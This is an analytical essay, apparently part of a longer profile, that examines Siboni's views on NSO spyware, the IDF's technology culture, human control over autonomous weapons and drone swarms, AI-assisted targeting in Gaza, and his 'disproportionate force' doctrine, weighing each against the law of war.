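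Neither argument answers the charge that NSO's customers spied on journalists. The charge could be true even if critics singled out an Israeli company, as they may well have. Amnesty International's laboratory reported traces of Pegasus on 37 phones, and the Canadian research group Citizen Lab confirmed the findings. There was better reason to doubt the list of 50,000 phone numbers, because Forbidden Stories and Amnesty wouldn't explain where it came from. If Israel approved every sale under its export law, it shares responsibility for NSO's choice of customers.

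Later events have weakened his defense further. The American government blacklisted NSO. Ynetnews' *Espionage, targets and a scandal* accuses the company of selling indiscriminately to autocrats, though it adds that some abuses were unfairly linked to its technology. In 2025 an American court awarded WhatsApp and its owner almost $170 million over the hacking of about 1,400 accounts, according to Israel Hayom's *Israeli spyware firm slapped with massive fine over alleged WhatsApp hacks*. The judge later cut the sum sharply. Stricter licensing might have been the better commercial policy too, since Israel wants exports to help pay for its weapons industry.

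### Technology and the fighting ethos

In *How Israel became a cyber and technology superpower* (JISS, 2023), Siboni credits the IDF with much of the success of Israel's technology industry and calls it a locomotive pulling the economy. Conscription lets the army choose from nearly everyone in each age group, and its technology units start selecting recruits while they are still in school. The army trains them and gives them several years of practical work. Thousands then leave for civilian jobs every year, and many start companies.

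Cohen and Freilich (2024) give a similar explanation in *Israel*, a study based on the book they wrote with Siboni. Three of their five main factors involve the army directly, and the other two are cyber education and a national culture of "chutzpah". This is a plausible account of where the skills come from. But the growth figures in Siboni's article show only that the industry expanded, not how much of that growth came from the army rather than from state research grants or foreign investment.

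He also saw harm to combat units. According to an internal IDF survey that he cites, the share of men motivated to serve in them fell from 73% in 2020 to 66% in 2022. Among women it fell from 60% in 2018 to 48% in 2022. A senior commander blamed the decline on the best recruits going to technology units, which left combat units with those who hadn't been selected elsewhere.

Two years later Siboni's criticism was much harsher. *What Happened to the IDF?*, which he wrote with Winner, blames a growing focus on technology for eroding the IDF's combat ethos. JISS's *Oslo Accords* page dates the article to November 25, 2025. In the abstract, on Siboni's JISS author page, they also blame a decline in military doctrine and training, and they want a return to "an ethos of existential mission". About eight months after the article, the same two authors called for robots in every battalion.

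Siboni, Bazak and Perl Finkel (2018) had already argued, in *The Development of Security-Military Thinking in the IDF*, that the army had come to rely on better technology more than on better doctrine. They noted that the army, despite its great superiority, had taken too long to achieve only partial results against Hezbollah in 2006 and Hamas in 2014. Major General Yaniv Asor has also complained that an ideal of "significant and technological service" has worn away the warrior ethos, according to Israel National News' *Yaniv Asor*. He gave the example of a technology unit that encouraged soldiers to go home early during the week.

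Siboni's positions on weapons are reasonably consistent. He can want better machines and still think that commanders have used technology as a substitute for doctrine. Putting robots into ordinary combat teams might even help, because it would give the soldiers who fight some of the prestige of technical work.

Drone swarms need people to program them, maintain them and update them every few weeks as the enemy adapts, and the expanded arms industry would need engineers as well. Siboni and Winner acknowledge that engineers are much harder to develop and retain than factories are to build. The army would look for them among the same talented 18-year-olds whom the combat units are already losing. In 2023 Siboni wrote that this tension requires a national response, and he pointed to programs that retrain discharged fighters for technology jobs. Those programs may make combat service more attractive,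 but they don't increase the number of talented recruits, and his plans for swarms and arms production would increase the demand for them.

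## How much may a weapon decide for itself, in his view?

Siboni would let a weapon navigate, search and sort information by itself, but he wants a person to control any use of lethal force against people. He and Winner stated this rule in 2026. In 2014, he and Yoni Eshpar, a political analyst, looked for a middle course between banning autonomous weapons and leaving them unregulated, but did not set this limit. The rule is hard to reconcile with the swarms that Siboni and Winner want Israel to build, because a swarm may find targets much faster than anyone can check them.

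### The three positions of 2014

Siboni and Eshpar sort unmanned systems into three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person operates everything remotely. At the middle level, the machine does some tasks itself, such as driving along a set route, while a person handles the rest. A fully autonomous system would carry out its whole mission alone. They wrote that no army had one, because of operational and technological limits.

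Siboni and Eshpar use mines to show how one level of autonomy shades into the next. The simplest mine explodes under pressure from any source. A more sophisticated one measures the weight or magnetism of a passing vehicle and explodes only if the readings match its criteria. They imagine a successor that recognizes military targets entering an area and intercepts them with little or no supervision. Each version is more autonomous than the last, which increases the moral worry, but it is also better at sparing the wrong target, which strengthens the moral case for autonomy.

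Much of the worry concerns three rules of the law of war, which Siboni and Winner define in their 2026 paper:

- Distinction: an army must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects.
- Proportionality: the expected incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage of the attack.
- Precaution: an army must do everything feasible to avoid or minimize harm to civilians, including canceling an attack.

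The debate intensified in late 2012, when Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons and the US Department of Defense told its offices to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Siboni and Eshpar divide the participants into three camps.

Those who want a ban argue that a machine will never understand a complicated situation well enough to obey the rules on distinction and proportionality, and that it is unclear who should be held responsible if it kills the wrong person. They think weaker rules would fail because the technology would leak to states and groups that accept no limits. Their model is the 1997 Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines, which 161 states had signed by the time of the article.

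Those who prefer to wait reply that fully autonomous weapons are still far off and that a ban might block machines that would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. A machine doesn't fear death or want revenge, so its makers could program it to hold fire, when in doubt, until someone shoots at it. They add that states have agreed to give up only weapons that they could define clearly and whose effects they already knew.

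The third camp, which one might call controlled containment, accepts that a sweeping ban is excessive and has no chance, but fears that once the technology matures it will be too late to restrict. Its best argument is that autonomy arrives gradually, one function at a time, and partly through civilian products such as self-driving cars. There may never be an obvious moment to start restricting it, so the rules have to develop alongside the weapons.

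Siboni and Eshpar chose containment, partly out of national interest. Israel was already a leader in this technology, and they wanted international rules that would make its own use legitimate and unrestrained use by others harder. They recommended official guidelines for weapons developers, a role for lawyers and ethicists from the start, cooperation with other democracies, and open public discussion.

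This is a sensible program, but part of their case against a ban also counts against containment. If the less scrupulous powers won't sign a treaty, they may not follow agreed norms either.

They also expected weapons to settle at a "mid-point between automation and full autonomy", because more autonomy brings more operational and ethical problems.

### Losing control by degrees

Siboni and Winner describe three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve every strike. With a human on the loop, the system does much of the work while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system selects targets and attacks alone. By 2026 Siboni was less confident that weapons would stay at the middle level.

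They say most armies are moving through the intermediate stages and have not adopted the last one, so by their account the 2014 forecast has held up so far. They worry that an army could slip from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without deciding to. Suppose a supervisor has ten seconds to stop each strike. Enemy drones get faster, so a software update shortens the window to five seconds, and a later one shortens it to two. Eventually nobody can react in time, even though the stop button still works.

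Operators' tendency to defer to the machine, known as automation bias, makes this worse. An officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row will probably look less hard at the next one. This can happen even when the software only advises, which is why Siboni and Winner want safeguards well before the moment of firing. Any system that influences the choice of targets should have:

- a legal review;
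- reliability tests;
- full documentation of its data sources;
- an assessment of how well people can explain its outputs;
- a means for a person to override it;
- a clearly defined line of command responsibility.

They also say that no unmanned system may ever use lethal force against people without effective human control. In their view, the army's doctrine should specify what the responsible person knows, when that person gives approval, how he or she can stop an attack, and what he or she answers for if it goes wrong.

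The list covers the right subjects, but Siboni and Winner don't say how reliable a system must be or how long a person needs to evaluate a target. An army could pass the legal review and file the documentation while giving its operators only two seconds to evaluate a target.

As in the 2014 article, Siboni thinks that autonomy has no single threshold, that the fuss over "killer robots" misses most of the problem, and that democracies should work out standards together. But in 2014 he and Eshpar took seriously the idea that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, while his later work with Winner puts more weight on the mistakes machines make when fighters and civilians are mixed together and information is incomplete.

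### One operator and a hundred targets

Siboni and Winner accept that as a swarm grows, nobody can directly control every platform in it, so they want the swarm to choose routes, keep formation and allocate targets at least partly by itself. They concede that its supervisor becomes increasingly removed from its decisions, but they still require effective control over lethal force.

Suppose a swarm identifies 100 groups of enemy fighters, and one operator has 60 seconds before they scatter. That leaves 0.6 seconds for each group. At 20 seconds each, one operator would need 33 minutes, and the army would need 34 operators working at once to finish within the 60 seconds.

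Checking a sample doesn't help much. Suppose the swarm is wrong about 10 of the 100 targets and the operator checks 10 at random, spending six seconds on each. Even an operator who recognized every mistake they saw would, on average, catch only one of the 10 wrong targets, and the swarm would attack the other nine.

Siboni and Winner propose that Israel set rules in advance for which actions a swarm may take alone, which need authorization, and when a mission must end automatically.

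Such rules can work well where targets are easy to recognize and civilians are absent. An officer can understand beforehand what it means to let a swarm attack any missile boat in a closed stretch of sea for the next hour. In a town, the important facts may change after the officer approves the rule. A fighter may surrender or a family may come out of a building, and the officer will have decided on a category of target without deciding anything about these people.

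Automatic termination solves the easier part of this problem. A swarm can stop when it runs out of time, leaves its area, loses contact or reaches a set number of strikes, because software can measure all of these. To stop for a surrender, it must recognize one, and Siboni and Winner list surrender among the things a machine may fail to understand.

They made a related argument about soldiers in JISS's *The IDF Needs to Return to Its Core Values* (2026). The IDF's first value used to be commitment to the mission "in light of the objective", and they criticize a 1994 revision for dropping the objective. They say a soldier who doesn't know the purpose of an order becomes a "robotic executor" who can't adapt when conditions change. A swarm working from preset rules has the same limitation. They also expect a soldier to refuse a manifestly illegal order, but a swarm has no person aboard who could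 refuse one.

The rule can still hold if it lets a swarm move, search, jam and attack other machines by itself, but requires a person's approval before it attacks people. Shooting down incoming drones, where seconds matter most, would then be mostly unaffected. Attacks on people would be much slower, because an operator who took 20 seconds to approve each one could approve only three a minute, however many drones were waiting. This is probably the best reading of the rule, but Siboni and Winner never say that they accept the loss of speed. They also predict that commanders under pressure will come to prefer the faster system.

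### A treaty or national rules

The Red Cross and the United Nations want international limits. Siboni and Winner report that the Red Cross called in 2025 for meaningful human control over the use of force and warned that time for effective regulation was running out. The UN has called for a ban on systems that can kill without human control or oversight. Siboni and Winner paraphrase its objection as "politically unacceptable and ethically problematic", but the UN headline in their footnote has the stronger phrase "morally repugnant" in place of "ethically problematic".

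Siboni and Winner's rule is close to the UN's in that both would forbid a machine to kill people without human control, but the two differ in whom they would bind. Siboni and Winner want Israeli doctrine and common standards among democratic states, and they don't ask for a treaty. Their standards would leave out China and Russia, even though they discuss both countries' approaches to swarms.

Inspectors couldn't easily verify compliance with a treaty. They can count missiles, but a software update might let a drone that used to wait for a person's approval attack without it. A treaty may therefore not be enough, though it could still help by making violations more damaging to a state's reputation.

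Israel's official position is that the military commander has final authority over targeting, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, by the Israeli researchers Mimran and Dahan. Israel hasn't joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons and means of warfare, but Mimran and Dahan argue that it should review its targeting software anyway. Siboni and Winner's proposed legal review would do much of what they ask, since it applies to software that only recommends targets.

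### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The war in Gaza has already tested how much difference human approval makes. The IDF used a system called Gospel to recommend targets. According to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, the IDF also used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

According to Mimran and Dahan's summary, +972 alleged that officers spent an average of about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked and checked little except whether the target was male or female. It also alleged that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Mimran and Dahan call this alarming if accurate.

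The IDF replies that it uses such systems only early in the process, to gather intelligence. A suggested target then goes to a target room, where more senior intelligence officers, operational staff and legal advisers examine it and sometimes reject it. The IDF also says that Gospel shows intelligence researchers the information behind each recommendation so they can examine it independently.

Both accounts could be true. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name and the target room an hour. But further approvals add little protection if the later reviewers look mostly at what the software produced instead of at evidence of their own. If Lavender marked 1,000 people and 10% were mistakes, the reviewers would have to catch 100 mistakes. The share of targets they reject would help show how well they do this, but Mimran and Dahan don't give it. They do warn that automation bias is hard to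 avoid in intense fighting.

The wider dispute about the IDF's conduct doesn't settle the matter either. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the army by citing retired American commanders who found "overall compliance" with the law of armed conflict. They had visited Israel, where the IDF briefed them on its operations. Their experience gives their finding some weight, but a briefing from the army they were assessing is weak evidence about its mistakes.

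Critics doubt that anyone answers for those mistakes. Israel had convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since October 7, according to +972's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (2026). Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *‘The film distorts reality’* that the IDF's chief legal officer, Itai Ofir, rejected a documentary's allegations of war crimes as disconnected from reality and described continuing investigations. The low number of convictions doesn't prove that soldiers committed crimes. But Siboni and Winner's standard depends on someone accepting responsibility, and it would mean little if investigations rarely held anyone accountable.

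Siboni and Winner give this only a few sentences in their 2026 paper. They note that Israelis are debating AI-assisted targeting, that supporting a decision differs from making one, and that even a support tool can create automation bias. They don't mention Gospel, Lavender, the 20 seconds or the IDF's reply. This is a serious gap, because Gaza is the obvious place to look for evidence of the erosion they fear. They were also well placed to fill it, since Winner headed an operational planning team in the IDF's Southern Command, whose area includes Gaza, though secrecy may have limited what he could write.

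### Lawyers and commanders

Siboni's demand for legal review is somewhat surprising because he has complained elsewhere that lawyers have too much influence over the army. The summary of a 2026 article in his JISS archive describes a "troubling pattern of legal encroachment on the battlefield", in which the legal system has moved beyond a supporting role. According to a letter he and Winner signed, reported by Israel National News, casting early legal suspicion on military activities has a "chilling effect" on the security forces.

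The article on core values, from about the same time, explains his objections more fully. In it, Siboni and Winner criticize the "juridification" of the army's ethos and the central role of its chief lawyer in shaping the ethical code. They want combat commanders to write the code. But they keep the rules on distinction and proportionality, and they want soldiers to behave morally toward enemy civilians.

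The two demands are compatible because a lawyer can review a weapon before the army buys it without supervising the commander who uses it. Siboni also disputes the lawyers' interpretation of the law without rejecting the law itself. For example, a JISS paper in his archive argues that siege is lawful when it follows international law, although Israel's attorney general and chief military lawyer reportedly considered it illegal.

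Swarms would make the separation harder to maintain. If an army sets a swarm's rules before the battle, it also has to make most of the legal judgments then, and lawyers would have more say over how the swarm fights. Someone would have to turn "excessive" harm into an instruction. *The Second Lebanon War* (2008), an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, describes defining the word either by an algorithm that compares enemy civilians killed with compatriots saved or by the gut feeling of a sensible person. Software could apply the algorithm, but somebody would first have to choose the ratio. Siboni and Winner say that commanders must put their own citizens and soldiers first, but a programmer couldn't derive a ratio from that rule.

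Some evidence also counts against the complaint about encroachment. The Jerusalem Post reported, after many conversations during and after the war, that as many as three dozen full-time lawyers from the IDF's international law department gave commanders the legal advice they had asked for. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research center, argues that an independent military prosecution is the best protection soldiers have against legal action abroad. On that view, Siboni should want the lawyers to be independent for the soldiers' sake.

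### "Disproportionate force"

*Disproportionate Force* (Siboni, October 2008) is the paper hardest to reconcile with his later concern for the law of war. In it, he proposed that Israel respond to a large conflict with Hezbollah or in Gaza with a disproportionate strike against the enemy's weak points as a primary war effort. In Lebanon, he argued, Israel should attack Hezbollah's military capabilities and also "economic interests and the centers of civilian power". The closer Hezbollah was to the Lebanese government, the more Israel should target the state's infrastructure. He expected the memory of such a blow to deter Lebanese and Syrian leaders for a long time.

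"Disproportionate" here most naturally means out of proportion to the attack that Israel is answering. The legal test of proportionality instead compares the expected harm to civilians from a particular strike with its military advantage. If an enemy fires one rocket and Israel destroys 50 rocket stores in an empty desert, the response is far larger than the attack but easily passes the legal test. A single bomb that kills one junior fighter in a crowded clinic might be a small response and still fail it. Defenders of a harsh response are right that it can be larger than the attack and still be legally proportionate. *Who says war has to be proportional?*, a 2006 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, made a similar point when it argued that no country limits itself to the amount of force first used against it.

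The choice of targets is harder to defend. Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only military objectives. A bridge that carries rockets to the front may qualify, but an economic interest or a center of civilian power doesn't qualify just because its loss would hurt the government. Deterring leaders for years is also a much vaguer benefit than the "concrete and direct" advantage that the legal test requires. Siboni could make the serious moral argument that deterring a war saves lives on both sides, but that wouldn't change which targets are lawful.

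Eisenkot, then the head of the IDF's Northern Command and later Siboni's co-author, went further in the same debate. INSS's *The IDF's New Response Policy vis-à-vis Hizbollah* quotes him promising to apply disproportionate force to every village from which Hezbollah fired on Israel. In his view these were "not civilian villages but army bases". Hezbollah did put weapons in villages, and a house that holds rockets can be a lawful target, but calling the whole village a base removes the need to establish which houses hold them.

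Effective human control wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake. An officer who mistook a village for an army base could understand, evaluate and approve every strike on it and accept responsibility afterward, and using a swarm would only speed up the destruction.
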